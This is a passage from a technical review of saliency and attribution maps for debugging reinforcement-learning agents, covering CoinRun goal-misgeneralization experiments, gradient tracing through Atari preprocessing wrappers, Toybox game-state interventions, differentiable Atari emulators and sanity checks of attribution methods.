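CoinRun later became part of Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the collection, says that the Procgen version no longer paints the squares and is significantly harder as a result. An agent trained on the original game and tested on the Procgen version loses the information in the squares, which a frame stack would otherwise provide.

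*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) tested whether CoinRun agents pursue the coin or just run to the end of the level, where the coin always is during training. When jbkjr and Langosco put the coin in random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end. They then drew maps on the altered levels, using the network and mapping tools that Hilton's team had published. Maps of ordinary levels had shown the coin raising the agent's estimate of success, but the maps of the altered levels generally didn't.

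Jacob Hilton, who also co-authored the Procgen paper, pointed out in a comment under the post (as Jacob_Hilton) that the altered levels came from the Procgen version and lacked the grey squares. He wrote that the observations were further from the training data than the researchers may have realised, and directed them to published networks for both versions so that they could test the effect. None of the five comments is a reply from the researchers.

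The comparison had therefore moved the coin and removed the squares at the same time. Without the squares, the network would have treated whatever scenery was in the corner as a velocity. This may have affected the maps of the coin directly, because Hilton's team had found that one of the network's coin-detecting patterns also responded to a white square for horizontal velocity. Hilton also commented that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to choose which patterns to display and to score them, so a coin pattern with a weaker score might have dropped out of the display.

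Neither the maps nor the agent's behaviour revealed the mismatch. The reused agent still ran to the end of the level, much like the agents that jbkjr and Langosco had trained themselves. Comparing a training frame with a test frame would have shown the missing squares. Comparing maps of the corner from the two versions might also have worked, but only if someone had thought to look there.

The mismatch probably didn't affect the main conclusion. Hilton himself agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. The later conference version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), used agents trained and tested on variants of the Procgen game. The plain gradient of the value function highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The researchers concluded that the maps alone couldn't rule out some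 role for the coin, so they ran further tests. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's average estimate. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

They found another problem with the observation simply by watching an agent play. In their game Keys and Chests, the frame displays the keys the agent has already collected. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these displayed keys.

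### Robots and driving in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which an attribution map exposed a faulty wrapper, frame stack or reward in a robot, driving or trading agent. One reason may be that researchers typically draw the maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye, according to Beylier and colleagues. This can suggest an agent's strategy, but a developer looking for a bug would usually need to compare maps from training and evaluation, or from before and after a repair. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work that compared agents' maps with human visual attention. The two became more alike as the agents learned, and the remaining differences can help explain failures.

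The closest recent case is *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares driving agents trained only in simulation on simulated and real images. The ordinary agent's maps became less consistent on real images, while the maps of an agent trained with the paper's method stayed on the visual evidence that mattered for driving. The paper takes this as a sign that the method makes the agent rely less on the simulator's appearance. Relying on that appearance resembles using leaked information, but no code was at fault, and the paper doesn't claim a universal causal link between the maps and performance.

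Other recent work on robots has traced faults without relying on saliency maps. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines neural networks that imitate a four-legged robot's physics so that a policy can train inside them. Policies trained in rebuilt versions of such a simulator fell in all 80 episodes when tested in a physics program. The researchers found the cause of this severe fault in the environment by counting the falls in the training data. There were none in 10,000 recorded rows, so the simulators had never learned what a fall looks like and predicted one in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes.

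Comparing a policy with a second one can also help to locate a fault. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) investigates a compressed robot policy whose movements drifted along one axis. Two results suggest that the drift came from the policy rather than from how the simulator models contact between objects. The larger policy that served as the compressed policy's teacher did not drift under the same physics, and retraining the compressed policy on different data removed the drift without any change to the simulator. Both results come from one task in one simulator.

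*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) uses "attribution" in a different sense, to mean assigning a simulator's fault to one of its physical constants. The method checks recorded motion against polynomial equations that correct physics should satisfy. For seven faults that no single constant could explain, it reported that no such explanation existed, and it found no fault in either healthy simulator. A saliency map has no equivalent of this result, because it always has a brightest area, even when every score is tiny. However, the invariant method works only under narrow conditions, including clean recordings and, by default, a single faulty constant.

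### Grading the cases

A planted bug can show that a map responds to a known fault, but not that a developer would have found the fault without knowing about it. Others could check a claim about a real bug if they had the faulty code, maps from before and after the repair, and the change in score, but none of the real cases comes with all three.

The wrong frame stacking is the only real bug outside the network that anyone credits to a map, and it is described only in a single parenthesis. Rosynski and colleagues describe the value-stream errors better, but those errors were inside the network, and the faulty maps are not shown. The missing velocity squares were a well-documented bug outside the network, but a reader spotted them without a map. Developers rarely publish the bugs they fix, so the lack of a well-documented case is only weak evidence that maps seldom find such bugs.

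The table also includes the Sonic scoreboard that Song and colleagues investigated.

| Case | Where the problem lay | Grade | What the map added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint pixels in Atari frames | Observation | Planted bug | Evidence of which agents used the pixels |
| Wrong frame stacking | Frame stack | Real bug, merely asserted | Unknown, perhaps a reason to check the stack |
| Two errors in the value stream | Network | Real bug, documented in a paragraph | The location of the errors |
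| Bidirectional layers that didn't learn | Network | Real fault, documented in a paragraph | The location of the fault |
| Missing velocity squares in CoinRun | Evaluation environment | Real mismatch, well documented | Nothing, as a reader found it |
| Zero reward for being caught in Ms. Pac-Man | The game's scoring | Not a bug | A reason to examine the reward |
| Hidden obstacles in CoinRun | Single-frame observation | Design limitation | A step-by-step view of the agent's estimates |
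| Scoreboard in Sonic the Hedgehog | The game's display | Not a bug, but harmful to generalisation | A suspect, which covering the scoreboard confirmed |

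## Tracing influence back through the wrappers to the game itself

An ordinary map scores the numbers in the observation, which the wrappers have already processed. If a wrapper erased an object, the map can't show where that happened. A developer can trace influence further back by continuing the gradient through the wrappers to the raw screen, by altering the raw screen and rerunning the wrappers, or by changing the game itself.

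### The chain rule through the wrappers

The image wrappers perform simple arithmetic, so a backward pass can carry the gradient from the observation back through them to the screen. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* takes the maximum over two colour frames, converts the result to grey and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels.

Take the pixel at row 40, column 42 of the newest frame in the stack, counting from zero, and suppose that the gradient of the output there is 2. (Measuring brightness as a fraction of its maximum at every step makes the division by 255 drop out.)

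**Resizing** is by area averaging. Each screen pixel counts in proportion to how much of it lies inside the area that the small pixel covers, as TensorFlow explains for its equivalent function. This small pixel covers screen rows 100 and 101, half of row 102, all of column 80 and about 90% of column 81. The six screen pixels have these shares:

| Screen row | Column 80 | Column 81 |
|---|---|---|
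| 100 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 101 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 102 | 0.105 | 0.095 |

The screen pixel at row 100, column 80 therefore receives a gradient of 2 × 0.21 = 0.42.

**Greyscale** multiplies this by the colour weights listed in OpenCV's *Color conversions*. Red gets 0.42 × 0.299 = 0.126, green 0.247 and blue 0.048.

**The maximum** passes each of these numbers to the frame with the larger value and gives the other frame zero. Suppose a blinking red object with the colour (200, 70, 70) covers the pixel in the earlier frame, and the later frame shows blue water with the colour (60, 60, 180). Stable-Baselines3 compares the colour channels separately, so the combined colour is (200, 70, 180), which was in neither frame. The earlier frame receives the gradients for red and green, and the later frame receives the one for blue.

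Gymnasium's wrapper instead gets grey frames from the emulator and then takes their maximum. If the emulator uses the same weights, the object has a grey value of 109 and the water 74, so the earlier frame receives the whole gradient. With Stable-Baselines3, the mixed colour becomes a grey value of 121. An agent trained with one library and tested with the other would therefore receive a slightly different shade wherever objects blink.

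The scores of the six screen pixels, over all colours and both frames, add up to the original 2, because the shares and the colour weights each add up to 1. Comparing the totals checks the wrappers in a way that doesn't depend on what the network has learned. With the faulty green weight of 0.047 from the Seaquest example, the green scores would fall to 8% of their normal size and the total to 0.92.

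The raw-screen gradient still wouldn't show that the fish had vanished, because a change in any single colour channel would reach the network. The fish disappears because its differences from the water cancel across the three channels. A developer can make this visible by multiplying the gradient in each channel by the difference between the object's colour and the background's, then adding the three results before drawing the map.

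In a correct program, some parts of the raw screen have a gradient of exactly zero. With a frame skip of four, the wrapper discards the first two frames of every four, so half of the 16 screen frames behind a stack never reach the network. Cropped rows don't reach it either. The scores in a raw-screen map already belong to screen positions, so the map can't be misaligned the way a stretched map of the observation can.

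The main practical difficulty is that OpenCV and NumPy, the libraries that do this arithmetic, don't record gradients, so the developer has to rewrite the wrappers in a library that does. The rewritten version may not contain the bug, so the developer should feed the same screens to both versions and confirm that the observations match. Rounding to whole numbers also has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass has to treat rounding as if it left the values unchanged.

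### Altering the raw screen

Perturbing the raw screen requires no derivatives and uses the real wrappers, with any bugs they contain. The developer saves the raw frames behind one observation, paints over an object in them with the background colour, and reruns the wrappers and the network. A stack of four processed frames requires eight raw frames, because each processed frame combines two.

| Observation changes | Output changes | Likely explanation |
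|---|---|---|
| No | No | A wrapper had already removed the object |
| Yes | No | The object reached the network but made no difference to this output |
| Yes | Yes | The object reached the network and influenced the output |
| No | Yes | The developer compared the wrong arrays, or the network has another input |

When the observation doesn't change, the developer can save the array after every wrapper and look for the first array that is the same with and without the object. In the Seaquest example, the arrays would still differ after the maximum but not after the greyscale conversion.

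Another useful test is to perturb the observation directly, for example by painting a fish into it in a suitable grey. If the output responds to the painted fish but not to erasing the real one from the screen, the network can react to fish but isn't receiving them. This test is most informative when the bug exists only in the evaluation code, because a network that has never received a visible fish may respond arbitrarily to a painted one.

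The same comparison works for a whole blur map. Greydanus and colleagues use a mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. For an 84 by 84 observation, that corresponds to 12.5 rows and about 9.5 columns of the raw screen. With the mask scaled this way, an object that is salient in the observation's map should also be salient in the raw screen's map.

The wrappers can hide a perturbation even when they work correctly. If the developer erases a bright, stationary object from only one of the two frames, the maximum restores it from the other. A very small change can disappear in rounding, since one extra level of blue raises the grey value by only 0.114. Area averaging also fades small objects. A single-pixel white shot on a black background keeps at most 21% of its brightness, or 54 grey levels out of 255.

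### Changing the game instead of the picture

Erasing an enemy from the screen leaves it in the game, where it can still kill the player. To see how the agent behaves without the enemy, the developer has to change the game state, meaning the positions, score and other values the game stores.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen, uses a causal diagram to distinguish changing the pixels from changing the game state. The game state determines the pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, and the logits determine the action, which changes the game state. A saliency method changes only the pixels, so it can produce an image that the game could never draw, and the network's output for that image may not be meaningful. When the game state is changed instead, the game's own code draws the image.

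The diagram has a single box for the pixels. To locate a wrapper bug, a developer would need to split that box into the raw screen and the observation, with the wrappers between them. Changing the game state tests this whole path but doesn't show which step failed.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention. A distortion changes pixels without changing the game state. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept of interest, as when a reflected wall of bricks still has a tunnel through it. A "fat-hand" intervention unintentionally changes something else that matters. For example, teleporting the player to test its response to one enemy also changes its distance from the other enemies.

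In all 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues surveyed, researchers treated highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Three claims came with further evidence. For one of these, researchers placed an extra pellet next to a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised its route. Other claims were hard to test, such as one that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which concept is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should follow.

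### The Toybox games

The Arcade Learning Environment runs the original game programs and exposes their state only as an image or as 128 bytes of memory. To move a brick, a researcher must first work out which bytes represent it. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by rewriting games so that a researcher can pause them, edit the state and resume play. The collection contains Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Existing agents can train on these versions if the preprocessing is the same.

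The copies aren't exact because the original source code is unavailable. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) instead judged the copies by agents' scores, training ten agents with each of three algorithms on each game. They found roughly equivalent rankings in the two environments, but the Space Invaders scores weren't comparable because Toybox includes only that game's first level.

The original Amidar draws only some of its moving objects in each frame, while Toybox's version appears to draw them all. A wrapper without the maximum step could therefore lose enemies in the original game but pass every test in Toybox. Toybox also can't help find bugs in the original emulator, because it replaces that emulator.

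Foley and colleagues used their version of Breakout to test the popular claim that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball along the top of the wall. For each brick in turn, they removed the rest of its column, so that the agent needed to hit only that brick to complete a tunnel. An agent that aims for tunnels should hit that brick quickly wherever it is. But the agent trained for 10 million steps kept sending the ball to the right side, and the one trained for 50 million steps preferred the centre column. The researchers rejected the claim for these agents.

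An intervention can also fail because of how the game is programmed. Tosch and colleagues concluded that Amidar's enemies follow a fixed list of positions. If a researcher moves an enemy, it goes straight to the next position on the list, so the intervention changes very little. They therefore wrote other movement rules, including one in which enemies chase the player on sight. When they also placed the enemies near the player and disabled the player's jump, an agent trained with the fixed list died quickly under every new rule. It had apparently memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies.

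### Mirrored bricks, false scores and moved enemies

Atrey and colleagues applied the same approach to saliency maps. They trained actor-critic agents on Toybox's Breakout and Amidar, changed the game state, and compared gradient maps, blur maps and object maps. Object maps measure the effect of covering a whole object with the background colour.

In Breakout, the map of one frame strongly highlighted a tunnel in the bricks, as if the agent were aiming at it. The researchers reflected the bricks from left to right, and then reflected the ball and paddle as well. The highlight did not follow the tunnel with the same pattern and strength in either case. Sliding the bricks to the left weakened the highlight, and sliding them to the right strengthened it. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence. This rules out a general habit of aiming at tunnels, but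 the agent could still aim at tunnels in places where it usually digs them.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers held the display fixed, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. Every change reduced the reward the agent earned, usually because it died earlier, and the resets and random numbers reduced it most. The display therefore affected the agent's play, as the map had suggested. But the score's saliency varied over time in almost the same way in every condition, so it didn't show which changes would seriously reduce the reward.

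For object maps, the four correlations between change in reward and change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper describes all but one as insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them, so the relationship looks weak rather than absent.

The third experiment tested whether enemies became more salient as they approached the player, as they had appeared to in the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect. In the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant effect. Something else that varies with distance may explain the original pattern. The test also had less data for the other four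 enemies, so it could have missed a small effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses about an agent but can't establish an explanation by themselves. Their evidence comes from one algorithm and two games, and they present it mainly as a demonstration of the method. Still, one case where a highlight doesn't change with its supposed cause is enough to show that a map can mislead.

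This matters less for a suspected bug than for a theory about an agent's strategy, because a developer can confirm the bug by checking the observation, while testing the theory may take several changes to the game. In the Amidar result, the reward changed a great deal while the saliency barely changed, so a repair may have made a difference even if the saliency maps before and after it look similar.

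Researchers who can't edit the game can still do some of this by editing pixels. Atrey and colleagues note that they could have made the Breakout changes this way, though with more work. If a developer edits the raw screen, the edited image also passes through the wrappers.

### Differentiable Atari emulators

A gradient normally can't go back past the raw screen, because the emulator works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, June 2026) introduces two emulators of the Atari console that can carry gradients from the screen back to the console's memory, its joystick and the bytes of the game cartridge. One is written in Julia and the other in JAX, a Python library for computing gradients, and both run the original game programs.

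They do this by using one rule to run the game and another to compute gradients. For each discrete step, the emulator calculates the exact result, *hard*, and a smooth approximation, *soft*, and combines them as

$\text{soft} + \mathrm{sg}(\text{hard} - \text{soft})$

The function $\mathrm{sg}$ returns its argument unchanged when the game runs but has a derivative of zero. The value is therefore exactly *hard*, and the gradient is that of *soft*. Maier and colleagues prove that the game runs identically with and without the approximation.

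Suppose an instruction jumps ahead by $\delta$ bytes if a flag is set. The smooth version jumps by $\delta\,\sigma(\alpha z)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, $z$ is 1 if the flag is set and −1 if it isn't, and $\alpha$ controls the steepness. If $\delta$ is 10 and the flag is set, the game jumps by 10 whatever $\alpha$ is, but the gradient with respect to $z$ is 2.1 for $\alpha = 2$ and 0.15 for $\alpha = 6$. Maier and colleagues call these surrogate gradients, because the true derivative of the console is zero or undefined at such steps. Their size depends partly on $\alpha$, which has no effect on the game.

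Many steps don't need an arbitrary curve. When the console selects which object's colour to show at a pixel, the gradient goes to the selected colour, just as it goes to the frame that supplies the maximum in the wrappers. The exception is the column in which the console draws an object, because a column number, unlike a colour, can only change in whole steps. Maier and colleagues replace this step, for the gradient only, with one that spreads the object over neighbouring columns.

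Their gradient study shows why the replacement is necessary. They ran the original Space Invaders for 35 seconds and calculated how the screen depends on the joystick. Without the replacement, the gradient was zero everywhere, as if the joystick had no effect. With it, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the player's cannon. Tracing the cannon's movement back to the joystick gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and zero for up and down, which matches the game's controls. The test covered only one control in one scene, but the correct answer was known in advance, which is rarely true of a saliency map for a trained network.

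Maier and colleagues left the analysis of a trained agent for later work. In principle, a developer could connect the gradients of the network, the wrappers and the console to find which byte of memory influenced an action. But many of the interesting bytes store positions, so the answer would often depend on the replacement step.

The researchers checked their two emulators against Xitari, the emulator DeepMind released with its DQN work. Both matched it on all 64 games, in every byte of the console's memory and every pixel of the screen. The comparison covered 30 frames of memory and 60 frames of screen per game after start-up, or at most one second of play, so it could have missed differences that arise later.

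The comparison also exposed an error in Xitari. One game's demonstration mode reads extra memory on the cartridge before anything has been stored there, and uses the contents as random numbers. (The paper doesn't name the game, but Elevator Action is the only one of the 64 with this type of cartridge.) Xitari filled that memory using the computer's clock and ignored the seed, the number a researcher sets to make runs repeatable, so the game looked different on every run. Maier and colleagues found this environment bug without gradients, by comparing the two emulators' screen pixels, after a comparison of the console's memory had missed it. They fixed the seed in both emulators for their test and prepared a correction for Xitari.

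## Tests of whether maps depend on the network and reveal bugs

Nobody knows in advance what the correct saliency map for a trained network looks like, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. Some tests change the network's weights and check whether the map changes too. Others plant a bug and check whether the map looks different, or whether people shown the map can spot the faulty network. Most of this work used image classifiers, and it is unclear how much applies to agents.

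### Randomising the weights

If a map stays the same after a network's weights are replaced with random numbers, it can't be showing anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the output layer of a trained image classifier and drew the map again, then did the same with each layer below it until every layer was random. In a second version, they randomised only one layer at a time, leaving the others trained. The classifiers ranged from Inception v3, a deep network trained on photographs, to simpler networks for handwritten digits.

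They compared the maps with several measures. Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the layers became random. Maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not change in any of the networks, however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail this test can't help debug a model.

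Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores had become arbitrary. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The shape survives because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values. Suppose an alien in Space Invaders has a pixel value of 0.8 on a black background, and random weights produce gradients of 1 and −1. The alien's pixels score 0.8 or −0.8 and the background scores 0, so the map shows an alien even though the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect most prominent for images with a black background, which many Atari games have.

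They also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images. Gradient maps from these networks differed substantially from those of normally trained ones, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each digit. Someone who saw only that map could have thought it came from a working network.

### Why guided backpropagation changes so little

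An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network or any training. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps and found it strikingly similar to those from guided backpropagation. They also cite earlier theoretical work that found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) repeated the randomisation on VGG-16, another network for photographs. Several other methods that alter the backward pass, including one refined version of LRP, were also insensitive to the upper layers. The paper attributes this to positive aggregation, in which the altered backward pass mostly adds up positive amounts.

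A simplified backward pass shows how different outputs of a network can end up with similar maps. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit's new signal is twice its own signal plus its neighbour's. For one output, the signal starts as (1, 0) and becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). For another, it starts as (0, 1) and ends as (13, 14), so after three layers the two maps are almost the same. If each unit subtracts its neighbour's signal instead, the results are (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which are easy to tell apart. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals but keeps negative weights, so real maps should become less similar than the first two did.

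A method that fails the test can still reveal some bugs outside the network. If it mostly redraws its input, its maps will have a gap where a wrapper has erased a fish and will look scrambled if the frames are scrambled, even with an untrained network. But the developer could learn almost as much by displaying the observation. To find a leak or a wrong reward, the developer needs to know what the network has learned to use, and a method whose maps don't depend on the upper layers provides poor evidence of that.

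### The claim that agents are different

Rosynski and colleagues state that the finding about guided backpropagation does not seem to apply to the policies of deep reinforcement learning agents.

The paper doesn't appear to include a weight-randomisation test. Its listed experiments cover different agents, games, layers, streams and older frames, and one agent saved early in training. None of them randomises any weights, so the claim rests on how the maps of trained agents looked.

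Some of that evidence does suggest that the maps depend on something the agents learned, though it doesn't show which layers they depend on. An edge detector would mark every fish alike, but the Seaquest maps mainly marked fish at the agent's own depth. The paper also reports that the contrast between positive and negative scores grew as agents improved. One agent's plain gradient map also showed the depth pattern, and the plain gradient passes the randomisation test.

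The maps from the agent saved after 325 episodes are weaker evidence. Scores had begun to form around the objects under both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, with little difference between the two methods. There was no untrained network for comparison, so some of this pattern may not have come from training. The same is true of the early G1Grad-CAM maps. If an untrained network also highlights the fish under the altered ReLU rule, a developer could think an agent is learning when it never will.

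Rosynski and colleagues suggest that the pattern of positive and negative scores resembles the output of a Laplacian filter, a standard edge detector, except that it responds to whole objects. Many objects in an 84 by 84 frame are only a few pixels wide, so a response to whole objects would be hard to tell from a response to edges by eye.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a later paper on classifiers, supports their claim more strongly than their own experiments do. It argues that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. With a single object in the picture, a map that outlines the object looks right whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore uses images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trains networks on labels that depend on only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked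 different from those of a random network. Both it and the plain gradient passed this modified test.

An Atari frame contains several objects, only some of which matter, so guided backpropagation may well do better on agents than on photographs of a single bird. A developer can check this for a particular agent in a few minutes by randomising the network's layers from the top down. A standard DQN has five layers of weights, so the test takes only six maps per observation, including the original.

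### Five perturbation methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 observations from each game. They tested occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME, but not guided backpropagation, so their benchmark neither confirms nor refutes the claim about that method. They mention one earlier test of this kind on agents, for a single method that alters the backward pass. Their results also show that a method's suitability for agents can't be assumed, because one of the two methods that did worst on some measure was designed specifically for agents.

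Most of the methods produced clearly different maps once the weights were random. LIME scored badly on only one measure, which compares edge directions. Huber and colleagues think this is an artefact, because LIME divides a frame into the same patches whatever the weights are, so the patch borders create the same edges each time.

A more serious problem with the blur method was that its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which most directly affects the agent's decision. To find out why, they changed the method in two ways. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but measuring only the change in the chosen action's value, instead of the changes in the values of all actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

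The formula for the score suggests why. The output layer multiplies the last hidden layer's values by a table of weights $W$. If blurring an area changes the hidden layer by $\Delta h$, the blur score is

$S = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert W\,\Delta h\right\rVert^2$

For $n$ actions and independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average score is

$\frac{1}{2}\,n\,\sigma^2\left\lVert \Delta h\right\rVert^2$

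The score then depends mainly on how strongly the blur disturbs the hidden layer, and little on the particular output weights. The change in one action's value is $w_a \cdot \Delta h$, which can be positive or negative depending on that action's weights $w_a$. The original method works nearly as well for detecting that an object has been erased, because blurring an object that isn't there leaves the hidden layer unchanged. The modified version is better for finding out whether an object affects a particular action.

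A map that is sensitive to the weights may still rank the wrong pixels highest. Huber and colleagues checked the rankings with an insertion test. They covered the whole observation, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the frame), starting with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the agent's output should rise early, giving a large area under the curve. They ran the test with a black cover and with random pixel values, and measured the value of the state and the advantage of the chosen action. They also tested random maps for comparison.

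| Game | Situation, black cover: occlusion / random map | Action, black cover: SARFA / random map | Action, random cover: best method / random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 / 0.53 | 1.70 / 0.06 | −0.01 / −0.22 |
| Breakout | 3.16 / 2.13 | 0.53 / 0.07 | 0.85 / −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 / 0.51 | 1.22 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.13 | 0.87 / 0.89 |

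(The scores are comparable only within a game, and many of them vary widely between observations. In the last column, "best" means the best of all the methods in the main comparison.)

With a black cover, the maps were clearly better than random ones. With a random cover, the random maps beat every method in two of the four games when the researchers measured the choice of action. Much of this was due to the colour used to make the maps. When occlusion used grey squares instead of black ones, its score for the situation in Frostbite under the random cover rose from 0.56 to 3.54, but under the black cover it did little better than random maps. The researchers had tuned the methods' settings to do well on this test, so untuned maps might do worse.

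A perturbation map describes the agent's response to one type of change, so it makes sense to test for a suspected wrapper bug with a change that resembles it, such as painting an object in the background colour.

Huber and colleagues also noticed that none of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the in-game score as relevant, while every other method regularly did. The score carries a lot of information about the value of the situation but little about which action is best. A developer who suspects that an agent is exploiting the score display should therefore not rely on SARFA alone.

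### A harmless change in preprocessing can alter the map

Preprocessing can also change a map without affecting the agent at all. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, studied the simplest case, in which a program adds a constant to every pixel. Some programs scale pixels to between 0 and 1, while others use −1 to 0 or centre the values on zero. A network can compensate exactly for such a shift through the constants in its first layer. If a first-layer unit has weights $w$ and constant $b_1$, and the shift is $m$, the new constant is

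$b_2 = b_1 - w^{T}m$

Every later value in the network, including the outputs, then stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the map should also stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

A single unit with weight 2, constant 0 and input 0.5 outputs 1, and gradient times input also gives 1. Shifting the input by −1 makes it −0.5, and changing the constant to 2 compensates for the shift. The output is still 1, but gradient times input gives −1. The last row of the table adds a real bug, in which the shift occurs only in evaluation and nothing compensates for it.

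| Case | Input | Constant | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Shifted, with corrected constant | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Shifted in evaluation only | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1.0 |

In this linear example, neither map separates the harmless shift from the harmful one. The gradient is the same in all three rows, and gradient times input changes equally in both shifted rows. Only the output distinguishes them. (In a full network, the uncorrected shift would also switch some ReLUs on or off and so change the gradient.)

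Kindermans and colleagues tested the harmless case on a network that recognises handwritten digits, whose accuracy was 98.3% before and after the shift. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions, but gradient times input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was an image filled with the darkest value in the data, because this value shifts along with the input. The maps differed when the baseline was all zeros, which is black under one encoding and white under the other.

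Gradient times input can produce different maps for two agents from different libraries just because the libraries encode black differently. On a mostly black screen, the background scores zero if black is encoded as 0. If black is encoded as −1, a background pixel with a gradient of 2 scores −2, so the empty background shows up in the map. A developer comparing the agents might then look for a bug when the only difference is the encoding. Defining the baseline as a black screen that has gone through the same preprocessing as the agent's input avoids the problem.

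The shift can vary between pixels. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every input and corrected the constants as before. The checkerboard then appeared in the gradient times input map, and integrated gradients failed with all the baselines they tried. An agent's preprocessing could cause a similar problem by accident if it subtracts the average frame from every observation. Traces of that average, such as the walls of a maze, can then appear in a contribution map even if the network ignores them.

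Guided backpropagation passes this test but fails weight randomisation. Gradient times input fails this test but does better on weight randomisation, at least in the signs of its scores. The tests measure different things, so a developer should choose the one that matches the suspected bug.

### Four planted bugs in image classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, the second paper by Adebayo and colleagues, directly tests whether maps reveal bugs. The researchers planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and compared at least 15 attribution methods.

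| Bug | How the researchers planted it | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put all birds against a sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped 10% of the training labels | They looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Reset weights | Reinitialised the layers of a trained network from the top down | Several methods barely responded to the upper layers |
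| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | They often looked normal |

The misleading background is the bug most like a leak in an agent's observation. The network had clearly learned to use the background, because it labelled pictures of an empty sky or an empty bamboo forest correctly 97% of the time. To score the maps, the researchers compared them with an ideal map that put all the relevance on the background. Thirteen methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. A map of random noise scored close to zero.

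Scores were much higher with a second reference map, between 0.78 and 0.98. But that map was partly made from each method's own map of the background without the animal, so it was easier to match. One of the two methods that had scored below 0.08 now scored highest. The claim that the maps reveal the background is reasonable, but these scores are weak evidence of which method does so best. Making either reference map also requires already knowing where the fault is.

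To test wrong labels, the researchers compared maps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. A map can therefore show which part of an image the network uses without showing that the network learned the wrong answer.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of clothing pictures from a network trained on clothing with maps of the same pictures from three others, trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on photographs. The plain gradient maps looked alike, with SSIMs of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.57 respectively, but they ranked the pixels in unrelated orders, with rank correlations all within 0.003 of zero. The guided backpropagation maps looked even more alike, with an SSIM of about 0.8 in each case.

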